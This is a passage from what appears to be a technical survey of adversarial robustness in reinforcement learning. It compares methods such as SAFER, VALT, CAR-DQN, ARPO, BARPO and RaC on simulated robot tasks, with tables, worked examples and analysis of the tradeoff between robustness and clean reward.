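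Liu and colleagues tested SAFER on the Circle task with a ball and a car, and on the Run task with a drone and an Ant. The table gives the clean reward, then the reward and safety cost under whichever of the MC and MR attacks caused the higher cost. SAFER builds on CVPO, which has the same E-step but no defence. SA-PPOL is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a smoothness penalty. Without an attack, no entry had a safety cost above 3, and the limit was 5 per episode.

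| Task | CVPO | SA-PPOL | ADV-PPOL | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 622 / 710 / 44.8 | 706 / 761 / 55.8 | 468 / 667 / 2.1 | 610 / 661 / 2.0 |
| Car-Circle | 297 / 244 / 57.2 | 441 / 394 / 96.4 | 300 / 282 / 0.5 | 259 / 333 / 0.3 |
| Drone-Run | 347 / 388 / 71.3 | 338 / 258 / 70.0 | 266 / 299 / 1.5 | 193 / 220 / 0.7 |
| Ant-Run | 687 / 728 / 164.7 | 700 / 714 / 103.6 | 608 / 673 / 1.3 | 496 / 556 / 1.5 |

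SAFER's agents were about as safe under attack as ADV-PPOL's, even though they gathered their training data without being attacked. The best argument for corrupted data had been that the smoothness penalty failed on tasks with a safety limit. SAFER weakens that argument, because a different loss on benign data was enough to close the gap in safety. However, SAFER earned less clean reward than ADV-PPOL on three of the four tasks, and the tests used only the MC and MR attacks, one of which was part of SAFER's training.

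Liu and colleagues also counted safety violations during training and compared the best reward each method had reached with the violations it had accumulated by then. They report that SAFER reached the same reward with 4 to 20 times fewer violations across all four tasks.

At least part of the reduction in violations from ADV-PPOL to SAFER must come from something other than the absence of attacks, because SAFER also had far fewer violations than SA-PPOL, which gathers its data without attacks too. SAFER is off-policy, unlike ADV-PPOL, so it needs less driving, and less driving means fewer violations. Isolating the effect of the attack would require counting violations for the same learning algorithm with and without it.

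### Real crashes and simulated ones

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so attacking an agent during training is dangerous only if the agent has to learn outside one, perhaps because no simulator reproduces its surroundings well enough. All of Liu and colleagues' agents trained in simulation, including the ones they attacked, as did the agents in the RARL, ATLA, WocaR-RL and VALT papers. Pinto and colleagues designed RARL so that a robot could face its worst disturbances in a simulator before facing milder ones in the world.

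Such a machine would also break safety limits early in clean training, with no adversary involved. SAFER's training involved violations too, though fewer. The finished policy may also keep breaking limits. In the 2022 experiments, policies with no robust training still had a clean safety cost of about 4.5 per episode on Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle, while the policies trained under attack had 1.2 or less. A robot that works for years might therefore do less harm in total if it was trained under attack.

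None of these researchers trained one physical robot under attack and another without to compare the number of accidents. The claim that training under attack is more dangerous rests on a sensible argument and on violations in simulation. The argument is probably enough for something like a car in traffic, but the extra harm might be small for a light walking robot on a padded floor.

### What clean recordings leave out

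In offline reinforcement learning, the agent never interacts with the environment during training. For example, a robot could learn to walk only from recordings of another robot, which would avoid the falls and other mistakes of a beginner. This is the safest way to train, but recordings of skilled walking may not show the robot what to do when something goes wrong.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) tested this on simulated robots with faulty motors. Each motor delivered a fixed percentage of the commanded torque throughout an episode, from 70% to 130% on Hopper and HalfCheetah and from 50% to 150% on Ant. They searched for the worst combination of faults with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, mixes them to make new ones and retains those that lower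 the robot's return.

Three offline methods were trained on recordings of an expert policy, of a half-trained "medium" policy, and of both together. They are compared with three ordinary online methods, which explored the simulator without an adversary. The table shows each group of three's average return, first clean and then with the worst faults.

| Robot | Expert recordings | Expert and medium | Medium recordings | Online training |
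|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 / 376 | 2,289 / 462 | 1,733 / 649 | 3,039 / 426 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 / 595 | 9,756 / 1,817 | 5,536 / 3,281 | 7,187 / 4,180 |
| Ant | 4,467 / −1,280 | 4,323 / 1,459 | 3,980 / 1,711 | 5,641 / 1,427 |

(For Hopper with mixed recordings, Ayabe and colleagues print an average of 700 under attack, but the three returns that they list average 462.)

Robots trained on recordings of the more skilled policy were more fragile. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because a less skilled policy visits more states and tries more actions, so its recordings include more of the situations a fault can cause. HalfCheetah is weak evidence for this, because its more robust policies were also much slower, and a slow robot may be easier to control with bad motors. Ant is more convincing, because training on the medium-skill recordings instead of the expert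 ones lowered clean return only slightly and greatly improved return under attack. Online training on Ant did better than the expert recordings both with and without attacks.

The experiment shows that agents can learn very different things from different benign data. It does not show that corrupted data are necessary, because none of these agents trained under attack. A SAFER car keeps driving with its current policy and records its own mistakes, so it is more like the online agents here than the ones that learned from an expert.

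Adding an attack to clean recordings afterwards, to supply events they lack, can make the policy worse both with and without the attack. Ayabe and colleagues altered the actions in expert recordings as if the motors had been faulty. With the worst faults, the clean return on HalfCheetah fell to 857, and the return under attack fell from 595 to 21. The altered recordings were wrong because they paired a weak torque with the movement that the original torque had produced. To learn to handle a weak motor, the robot needs examples of commands that compensate for it and of what happens next, and a healthy robot seldom produces any.

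Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced the readings in CVPO's buffer with false ones. On Ball-Circle, the clean reward dropped from 622 to 296 and the clean safety cost rose from zero to 17. The altered data might show a car steering outward at the edge when it had actually done so from a safe position. SAFER avoids this by training its critics on unaltered records and using false readings only to train the policy.

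### Where the extra steps come from

The claim that training under attack doubles the amount of data comes from alternating training. ATLA's walker and adversary take turns learning, and PPO needs fresh data for each, so the trainer has to run the simulator separately for the two. Half of the steps train an adversary that won't be used afterward.

Nakanishi and colleagues list how many steps each method took in their experiments. The figures are in millions.

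| Method | Attack while gathering data | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with or without the SA penalty | No | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| WocaR-RL (PPO version) | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| ATLA and PA-ATLA | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| SAC, with or without the SA penalty | No | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| SAC-PPO | Half the time | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 13 |
| VALT | Half or all of the time | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

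For a physical robot that acts 50 times a second, 5 million steps would take about 28 hours of walking, and ATLA's 10 million about 56. Adversarial training can also more than double the number of steps. SAC-PPO pairs an efficient agent with an inefficient adversary, and on Hopper the agent needs half a million steps and the adversary another 5 million, for a total eleven times that of SAC alone.

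VALT disturbs the agent during training but needs no extra steps, because it computes the adversary from the agent's own critic. ADV-PPOL doesn't need a separate batch of data for its adversary either, because the corrupted trajectories that train its policy also train the critics that guide the attack. The extra steps come from using an adversary that learns by its own trial and error, and a trainer can attack the agent without one.

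The choice of learning algorithm affects the number of training steps more than the attack does. VALT trains on disturbed data, yet takes between a tenth and a third of the steps that plain PPO takes on undisturbed data. An engineer worried about wear on a real robot would reduce wear more by switching from PPO to SAC than by giving up the attack.

Training on benign data has no clear advantage in computing time. Liu and colleagues list slower training as a limitation of SAFER because its two calculations take more work than an ordinary PPO update. The MC attack that both SAFER and ADV-PPOL use can take up to 200 gradient steps to find a single false reading, whether the car acts on that reading or the reading is used only in the loss. Training time also varies among methods that use benign data. In the Atari tests, training with the SA penalty took about twice as long as training with RADIAL.

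On a physical robot, an attack during data collection has to be ready before the robot's next action, while a calculation in the loss can run after the robot has stopped. VALT-EPS avoids a gradient search during data collection even in simulation.

### When learning breaks down

The clearest measured case of instability comes from an experiment that Liu and colleagues ran alongside SAFER. They attacked a CVPO agent while it gathered training data, as ADV-PPOL does. Agents trained without the attack earned a clean reward of 622 on Ball-Circle and 297 on Car-Circle. Agents trained with it earned 4 and 0.4, so they had learned almost nothing. On Ant-Run, the attack during training raised the clean safety cost from 0.85 to 79, so training meant to make the robot safe under attack left it unsafe even without one.

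Yet ADV-PPOL learned well on all four tasks with the same attack. The problem seems to come from combining the attack with a buffer of old data. The attack changes whenever the policy does, so the buffer fills with false readings that were aimed at earlier policies. Each stored record also pairs a false reading of the present state with a true reading of the next one, which may disrupt the critics' learning. VALT also uses a buffer, but its critic learns from true states, and attacked data made its policies more robust.

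Attacking the agent too often can also hurt training. When Nakanishi and colleagues kept SAC-PPO's adversary on throughout data collection, the agent became too pessimistic to make progress, especially on Ant. With no adversary, it became too optimistic, so they settled on attacking during half of data collection. They report the same pessimism for VALT-SOFT on Ant. However, when they compared different shares of attacked data, the fully attacked policy finished close to the half-attacked one, so the effect may depend on the details of the run.

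SAC-PPO remained erratic on some robots even with the even split. On Walker2d, its clean return averaged 3,493, with a standard deviation of 1,473 across episodes. Ordinary SAC averaged 5,866 (standard deviation 47) and VALT-SOFT 5,604 (standard deviation 24). VALT-SOFT also gathered half its data under attack, so the attack alone cannot explain SAC-PPO's erratic results. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect the cause is that two learners are training against each other. The agent and the adversary have to improve at similar speeds, because if either gets ahead, the other has little to learn from.

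Training on benign data can fail. In 2022 Liu and colleagues put their MC and MR attacks into the smoothness penalty and trained policies with each on six tasks. Four of the twelve combinations failed, which they defined as earning less than 30% of the ordinary policy's clean reward. On Ant-Circle, both versions earned less than 1 point, compared with 187 for the ordinary policy. When they used the same two attacks on the acting agent instead, none of the twelve combinations failed. WocaR-RL's SAC version also collapsed, even though the robot never received a false reading while it was walking.

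## Why adversarial training lowers clean reward

A robust policy may earn less clean reward because no policy does well both with and without an attack, in which case better training cannot remove the loss. Or such a policy may exist, but training fails to find it. We can't tell which is true from the low clean reward alone, so it helps to start with a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### Two positions and a safe action

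Suppose a robot is at −0.05 or +0.05 with equal probability and makes a single choice. It gets a reward of 1 for steering towards zero, which means right from −0.05 and left from +0.05, and 0 for steering the other way. Standing still always gives a reward of 0.6. Without an attack, the robot can read its position, steer the correct way and get a reward of 1.

With a perturbation budget of 0.1, an adversary can report −0.05 as +0.05 and +0.05 as −0.05, so the same policy earns nothing. The adversary can also report 0 in both cases. The reading then contains no information about the robot's position, so a larger network or a longer memory would not help. The best average return under attack is 0.6, which the robot gets by standing still. It also gets 0.6 when nobody attacks, so robustness lowers clean reward by 0.4 whatever the training method.

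With a budget of 0.04, the adversary cannot change the sign of the reading. It can make a position of −0.05 read as anything from −0.09 to −0.01, and a position of +0.05 read as anything from 0.01 to 0.09. A policy that steers right on negative readings and left on positive ones therefore earns 1 with or without an attack. The adversary can make the two positions look the same only when the budget reaches 0.05, half the distance between them.

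Ordinary training may still produce a fragile policy at the smaller budget. Clean data contain only the readings −0.05 and +0.05, so a network that switches from right to left at 0.03 makes no mistakes on them. An adversary can then report +0.05 as +0.02 and make the robot turn the wrong way. Moving the switching point to 0 would fix this without lowering clean reward. If a robust training method taught the robot to stand still instead, the robot would also lose 0.4, but this time the loss would be avoidable and due to the training method.

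### Why a best robust policy may not exist

An optimal robust policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state, when each policy faces its own worst adversary. If $\nu^*(\pi)$ is the worst adversary for the policy $\pi$, the optimal robust policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*\circ\nu^*(\pi^*)}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi)}(s)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every state }s$$

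Without an adversary, a Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state, but the example with a budget of 0.1 has none. A robot that always steers right ignores its reading, so it earns 1 at −0.05 whatever the adversary does, and one that always steers left likewise earns 1 at +0.05. An optimal robust policy would have to earn 1 from both positions, so it would have to steer in opposite directions on identical readings. Standing still has the best average but is not the best policy from either position.

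We can still rank policies by their average return, but the ranking depends on how often each state occurs. If the robot started at −0.05 nine times out of ten, always steering right would have an average return of 0.9 and beat standing still. Robustness would then reduce clean reward by 0.1 instead of 0.4, even though the adversary would be equally strong.

This is a smaller version of the result that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. Many later researchers took that result to mean that robustness and clean reward conflict, and designed their methods to balance the two.

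### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, proved that the conflict disappears if no allowed false reading changes the best action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Their assumption is

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and every }\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)$$

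The ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for whatever reading it receives. By assumption, that action is also best for the true state, so the adversary cannot lower the policy's return. No other policy can get a higher return under attack, because false readings affect only which actions the robot chooses, and the ordinary optimal policy already gets the highest return that any choice of actions can produce. It is therefore also the optimal robust policy. In the steering example, the assumption holds with a budget of 0.04 but fails with 0.1.

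If the ordinary optimum is robust, something else must explain why ordinary training produces fragile policies. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to how training measures error. A deep Q-network picks the action it estimates to have the highest value, and training reduces the average error of its estimates over recorded states. That average can be small even when the errors at a few readings are large, as with the network that switched at 0.03. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which an estimate with a tiny average error leads to a good action in nearly every state, yet almost every state has a reading within the budget that leads to a bad one. If the largest error is tiny, only states close to where the best action changes remain vulnerable.

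Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the largest error near each recorded state. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, it reduces

$$\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\Big|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(\hat s,a)\,\Big|$$

and gives more weight to the transitions where this error is greatest. The agent acts on true readings throughout, so the data are benign.

In tests on four Atari games, training agents on the largest error made them robust with little or no loss in clean score. In RoadRunner, an agent trained on average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 with one. An agent trained on the largest error scored 49,500 without an attack and about 48,000 with one. In BankHeist, the agent trained on the largest error scored 1,356 with or without an attack, compared with 1,326 without an attack for the agent trained on average error.

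These results show that agents can be made robust without lowering their clean reward in those games. But the adversary could change each pixel by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness, which seldom changes the best move. The two attacks also worked one frame at a time, making the agent's preferred move less likely, rather than planning over a whole episode as a learned adversary can.

### How often the assumption holds

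Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare. They prove that every exception lies within the budget of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. For complicated tasks whose states consist of $d$ numbers, they estimate that these exceptions have a volume of around $\epsilon^d$, which is very small when $d$ is large.

That estimate is right for ties at isolated points, but ties usually form a boundary. Suppose a state has 17 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and the budget is 0.05. An isolated tie creates exceptions in a box with sides of 0.1, whose volume is $10^{-17}$. But if one action is best when the first number is below 0.5 and another when it is above, every state within 0.05 of that boundary is an exception, which is a tenth of all states. We should expect boundaries like this when values change smoothly, because any path from a state where one action is best to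 a state where another is best passes through a tie.

Volume can also be misleading because robots don't visit all states equally often. For example, when a robot balances a pole by pushing left or right, the best push changes direction near upright, which is where a good policy keeps the pole. These exceptions may fill a tiny part of the state space and still include most of the states the robot visits.

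The assumption is extremely restrictive if it applies to every state. If the states form a continuous range, we can get from any state to any other in steps smaller than the budget. Under the assumption, no step changes the best action, so the same action must be best everywhere. In the steering example, the best action can differ between the two positions only because there is a gap between them.

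Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, avoid the problem by instead letting the adversary show only nearby readings that have the same best action as the true state. They call the difference from the general problem negligible in complex environments, for the same reason as before. With this restriction the theorem holds in any environment, but a real attacker need not follow the restriction.

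The assumption fits robots even less well. Both papers prove their results for a finite list of actions, but a walker's torques vary continuously. A walker leaning two degrees needs a slightly different torque from one leaning one degree, so almost any false reading changes the best action a little. The slightly wrong torque might still reduce reward very little, but the theorem does not prove this, and on the narrow bridge small steering errors added up to a fall.

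### A price that can be calculated

Robustness can unavoidably lower clean reward even when the robot knows its exact state. This is easiest to see in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and the controller minimizes a sum of squared errors and squared effort. Engineers can often solve such problems exactly. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies the tradeoff in this setting. The later *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) also covers estimation, or working out the state from imperfect measurements.

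A one-step example shows where the price comes from. A robot is one metre off course and corrects a fraction $k$ of the error. Its cost is the square of the remaining error plus the square of the correction:

$$C(k)=(1-k)^2+k^2=\tfrac12+2\big(k-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

In calm weather the best choice is $k=0.5$, with a cost of 0.5. Now let an adversary blow the robot further off course, making the remaining error up to half as large again. The worst cost becomes

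$$C_{\text{adv}}(k)=2.25\,(1-k)^2+k^2$$

which is lowest at $k=9/13$, or about 0.69.

| Correction | Cost in calm weather | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $k=0.50$ | 0.500 | 0.813 |
| $k=0.60$ | 0.518 | 0.722 |
| $k=0.69$ | 0.574 | 0.692 |

The robust choice has a 15% higher cost in calm weather and a 15% lower cost under attack. No training method could achieve the lowest cost in both columns, because each requires a different correction. But the middle row, halfway between the two, has about a quarter of the extra calm-weather cost and three-quarters of the protection. When both costs are smooth curves like these, the first part of the protection adds much less to the calm-weather cost than the last part.

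The 2024 theorem does not rule out this loss of clean reward because it covers only false readings. Here the robot's reading is accurate, and the adversary disturbs its motion.

### How an attack can create a trap

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation for lost clean reward that does not depend on an unavoidable price. The paper first appeared in December 2025. It keeps the assumption that false readings do not change the best action, so the same policy is best with and without an attack. The two training objectives are

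$$\max_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\min_\nu V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network. Li and colleagues call the first standard policy optimisation and the second adversarially robust policy optimisation, or ARPO.

Gradient training changes the parameters a little at a time in whichever direction raises the objective. It stops at a first-order stationary policy, where the gradient is zero and no small change appears to help. Li and colleagues prove that, over $K$ updates, ARPO's average squared gradient is at most

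$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}}+\frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient, $\Delta$ is the possible improvement at the start, and $\delta$ measures how far the computed adversary falls short of the worst one. The remaining symbols describe how smooth and curved the objective is. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term, but the second shrinks only if the computed adversary gets closer to the worst one. We cannot infer from the bound whether the final policy performs well. The proof also relies on smoothness and convexity conditions that Li and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for deep networks.

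Ordinary training can also stop at a poor policy. They argue that the worst adversary adds more points where training can stop, and they demonstrate this with a problem that has two states, which we call "good" and "bad", and two actions, "push" and "rest".

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being in the good state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Push | −0.45 | 30% |
| Bad | Rest | −0.10 | 1% |
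| Good | Push | 0.50 | 80% |
| Good | Rest | 0.50 | 1% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy always pushes. Its average return over the two starting states is 1.03, while a policy that always rests averages −0.65. The adversary can report either state as the other, but this doesn't lower either policy's return because both ignore the reported state.

If training starts with a robot that always rests and there is no attack, pushing in the good state raises the return immediately. Once the robot pushes there more than about 78% of the time, the good state lasts long enough to make pushing in the bad state worthwhile too. Training then continues to the best policy.

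With the worst adversary, each of these steps seems harmful. If the robot starts pushing on the "good" reading, the adversary swaps the readings, so the robot pushes in the bad state and rests in the good one, which is the worst possible combination. If it starts pushing on the "bad" reading, the adversary leaves the readings alone and the result is the same. Pushing equally often in both states makes the swap useless, but the return still falls at first. A robot that pushes 35% of the time in both states averages about −0.94. Every gradual route from always resting to always pushing includes a return at least this low, so training stays at −0.65.

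In this problem, training ended at a poor policy from about a third of the starting policies. The loss is avoidable, because always pushing is better than resting and equally robust. In the steering example, by contrast, no policy was better than standing still under the larger budget.

### The comparison on four robots

Li and colleagues then compared PPO with an ARPO version of PPO on four MuJoCo robots. The lowest attacked return is the minimum across six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

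| Robot | Clean, PPO | Clean, ARPO | Lowest attacked, PPO | Lowest attacked, ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 ± 638 | 2,101 ± 588 | 79 ± 2 | 1,001 ± 30 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 ± 22 | 2,095 ± 983 | 336 ± 252 | 1,270 ± 502 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 ± 526 | 1,412 ± 99 | −213 ± 103 | 1,079 ± 48 |
| Ant | 5,381 ± 1,308 | 1,709 ± 564 | −3,107 ± 1,071 | 1,648 ± 666 |

ARPO improved the lowest attacked return on every robot, but its clean return was 32% lower on Hopper and between 55% and 72% lower on the others. On Ant, an attack barely reduced the ARPO policy's return, but this is less impressive because its clean return was already two-thirds lower.

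The ± figures appear to be standard deviations over 50 episodes with one agent, which Li and colleagues selected as the median of 17 training runs. They show that the ARPO walker was far more erratic than the PPO walker, but not how much the results would change with retraining.

The ARPO agent on Hopper also scored higher under some attacks than without any. It scored 3,156 under the critic-based attack, over 1,000 points above its clean return, and with 50 episodes in each condition, that gap is much too large to be chance. It also scored 2,225 under the MAD attack, but that difference could easily be chance. An attack guided by a poor value estimate can accidentally push a robot toward better actions. If false readings can improve the robot's movement that much, its policy on true readings was far from the best available.

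### The adversary was probably only in the loss

In the pseudocode for the MuJoCo version of ARPO, the robot runs its current policy undisturbed and stores the trajectories. The algorithm searches for harmful readings only when it computes the loss, whereas the version in the convergence proof collects trajectories while an adversary falsifies the readings. The MuJoCo pseudocode includes an ordinary PPO term that the ARPO agents in the table did not have, but they presumably collected their data in the same way. If so, they learned from benign data, and attacks on the acting robot cannot explain their low clean return.

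The adversary in the loss is also weaker than the one in the theory. For each recorded action, it looks for the reading that makes PPO's objective worst. This is essentially RADIAL's loss with a gradient search in place of convex relaxation, so it also misses dangers that build up over several steps. Li and colleagues say that the practical objective is no longer equivalent to the ideal one. The two-state problem therefore gives a plausible but unproven explanation for the results on robots.

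A policy trained only on false readings may also lose clean reward simply because it has not learned how to act on accurate ones. ARPO's main loss trains the policy on the false readings that ARPO finds, with no separate term for true readings. SAFER, too, lost almost all of its reward on Car-Circle when its policy update left out true readings.

### BARPO and a less hostile adversary

BARPO, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, keeps the same perturbation budget but changes what the adversary tries to do. Instead of looking for the greatest harm, it looks for the reading that changes the policy's action most:

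$$\max_\theta V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu_\theta}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \nu_\theta(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

This is a bilevel problem because the objectives of the policy and the adversary are no longer exact opposites. If the adversary left every reading unchanged, this would be ordinary training, and if it minimised the return, this would be ARPO. BARPO's adversary lies between these extremes. The return under its attack is never lower than under the worst attack, so some of the dips that trap ARPO become shallower or disappear.

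The smoothness penalty in SA-PPO uses the same kind of search, but it penalizes the policy for changing its action, whereas BARPO trains the policy to take good actions on the false reading. In the same experiments, BARPO's lowest return under attack was higher than SA-PPO's on all four robots.

BARPO's adversary also lets training escape the trap in the two-state problem. It swaps the readings whenever the robot treats them differently, because that changes the robot's actions most, and it does so even when the swap helps the robot. Suppose the robot has always rested and now starts to push on the "bad" reading. It sees that reading when it is in the good state, so its return goes up. Training continues until the robot always pushes on that reading, after which pushing on the other reading also raises its return. Once the robot pushes on both, it no longer matters that the readings were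 swapped during training.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use the change of action as a guide to harm. They show that when an adversary searches for lower returns in small enough steps, a larger change of action goes with a larger guaranteed loss. The result covers only readings found by this search, so it does not show that the reading that changes the action most is the most harmful. The MAD attack, which searches for that reading, is often weaker than a learned adversary.

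The next table shows the effect of the new adversary separately from the effect of training on true readings. "With PPO term" means the loss also includes the ordinary PPO objective on true readings. Each entry gives the clean return and the lowest return under attack.

| Robot | ARPO | ARPO with PPO term | BARPO without PPO term | BARPO with PPO term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
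| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Both versions of BARPO beat plain ARPO on every robot, in both clean return and lowest return under attack. This is the best evidence that plain ARPO's losses were avoidable. If its robustness had required such a low clean return, no other policy could have improved on both figures, at least as far as these six attacks can measure robustness. The result does not show whether robustness would still require a smaller loss of clean return after perfect training.

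The PPO term alone restored most of ARPO's clean return, which supports the suspicion that the lack of true readings was part of the problem. It helped robustness less, as the lowest attacked return hardly changed on HalfCheetah and fell from 1,648 to 1,185 on Ant. Changing the adversary without adding the PPO term also raised clean return considerably, so the lack of true readings cannot be the whole explanation. In BARPO, the PPO term raised clean return on all four robots but reduced the lowest attacked return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

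Plain ARPO failed most obviously on Humanoid, the robot with the largest state in these tests. PPO had a clean return of 5,227 and a lowest attacked return of 910. ARPO scored only 551 and 522, losing almost all of PPO's clean return without gaining any robustness, and the robot had hardly learned to walk. BARPO without the PPO term scored 6,177 and 5,871, and adding the term raised these to 6,615 and 6,031. The Humanoid tests used only four attacks and left out SA-RL and PA-AD, so the attacked returns may be too high, but the clean returns don't depend on the choice of attack.

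## How much clean reward robustness costs, and how the balance is set

BARPO's robots kept most of their clean return, but that result depends on the weight $\kappa$, which Li and colleagues chose separately for each robot. The algorithm multiplies the loss on false readings by $\kappa$ before adding it to the ordinary PPO loss. Li and colleagues tried three values of $\kappa$. Each entry gives the clean return and the lowest return under attack.

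| Weight | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,151 / 959 | 4,672 / 1,615 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,669 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,636 / 1,083 | 4,401 / 3,254 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers clean return by 296 points and raises return under attack by 2,432. Raising it again to 1.0 lowers clean return by another 994 points and adds only 255 under attack. As in the example of the robot in the wind, each further gain in protection requires giving up more clean return. On Ant, the second increase is still worthwhile, since it lowers clean return by 533 points and raises return under attack by 1,412. Hopper does not fit the pattern, because the lowest weight gives the worst policy both with and without an attack.

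The perturbation budget, which sets how large a perturbation the policy must withstand, also affects the balance. A larger budget reduced clean reward more in the steering example and clean accuracy more in Lechner and colleagues' gesture network. Most MuJoCo studies keep the usual budgets so that readers can compare their results. The designer of a real robot would have to base the budget on how large its sensor errors could be.

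An engineer cannot tell from a weight of 0.3 how much return an attack could remove. It would be more useful to state the largest acceptable loss and have the algorithm find the weight.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Andam and colleagues do this with a family of methods called RaC, short for "Robustness as a Constraint". The engineer chooses a tolerance $\eta$, and training tries to keep the policy within

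$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\le\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\pi$ the next one. If the current return is 4,000 and the tolerance is 20%, the worst attack may remove at most 800 points.

Nobody can measure the worst case at every update, so RaC replaces the left side with an upper bound $C(\pi)$, which it calculates from benign data. RaC-SA uses the bound behind the smoothness penalty, and RaC-Radial uses the one that combines this penalty with RADIAL's loss. After each batch of data, the algorithm changes the penalty weight $\lambda$:

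$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\nu\,\big(C(\pi)-\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|\big)\big\}$$

Here $\nu$ is a small step size. Suppose that $\nu=0.0001$ and the policy may lose 800 points. If the bound is 1,000, the policy breaks the constraint and $\lambda$ rises by 0.02. If the bound is 700, the policy meets the constraint and $\lambda$ falls by 0.01. The policy's own update follows the direction

$$\nabla J-\lambda\,\frac{\|\nabla J\|}{\|\nabla C\|}\,\nabla C$$

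The fraction makes the two gradients equally long. With $\lambda=0.1$, robustness therefore pulls on the policy a tenth as hard as reward does.

A third version, RaC-Mono, has no tolerance and requires only that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next. It estimates that return with a worst-case critic like WocaR-RL's.

The next table gives the return under the Robust SARSA attack for three tolerances. The last column shows how much of its clean return the policy with the best tolerance lost under the worst of three kinds of attack.

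| Robot | Method | 10% | 20% | 50% | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 | 37% |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 | 53% |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 | 43% |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 | 33% |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 | 17% |

A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results. A stricter tolerance did not always make the policy more robust, and RaC-Radial did very badly on HalfCheetah at 10%. Andam and colleagues do not give the clean returns for each tolerance, so we can't tell how much clean reward was lost at the stricter settings.

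The tolerance does not work as a limit, since the last column shows that five of the six policies lost more clean reward than their tolerance allowed, and the sixth lost 4% when it was allowed 50%. Part of the mismatch may arise because training uses discounted return, while the tests add up reward over whole episodes. RaC also leaves out the part of the bound that accounts for the change from $\pi_k$ to $\pi$, and it estimates the largest reward from recent data.

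A more basic problem is that the bound is too pessimistic. In the earlier example with one motor, the bound was 4,000 for a robot whose return could not exceed 100. A tolerance of 50% would allow that robot to lose at most 50 points, so the bound would be at least 80 times the allowed loss and $\lambda$ would keep rising. RaC caps $\lambda$ at a maximum, which Andam and colleagues chose from four values between 0.05 and 1. If $\lambda$ reached that maximum early in training and stayed there, RaC would act as a fixed penalty with better-scaled gradients. The published training curves show returns but not $\lambda$, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

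RaC also needs tuning. The search for the SA penalty covered four weights, while the search for RaC covered four maximum values and four step sizes for $\lambda$, as well as the three tolerances.

### Eight methods under 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues compared RaC with five older methods or combinations of them. Every policy had two layers of 64 units and trained for 2 million steps, and the budgets were the usual ones. For each policy, they then trained 2,328 attackers: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust SARSA. These attackers covered 776 settings, each with three random starting points. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers.

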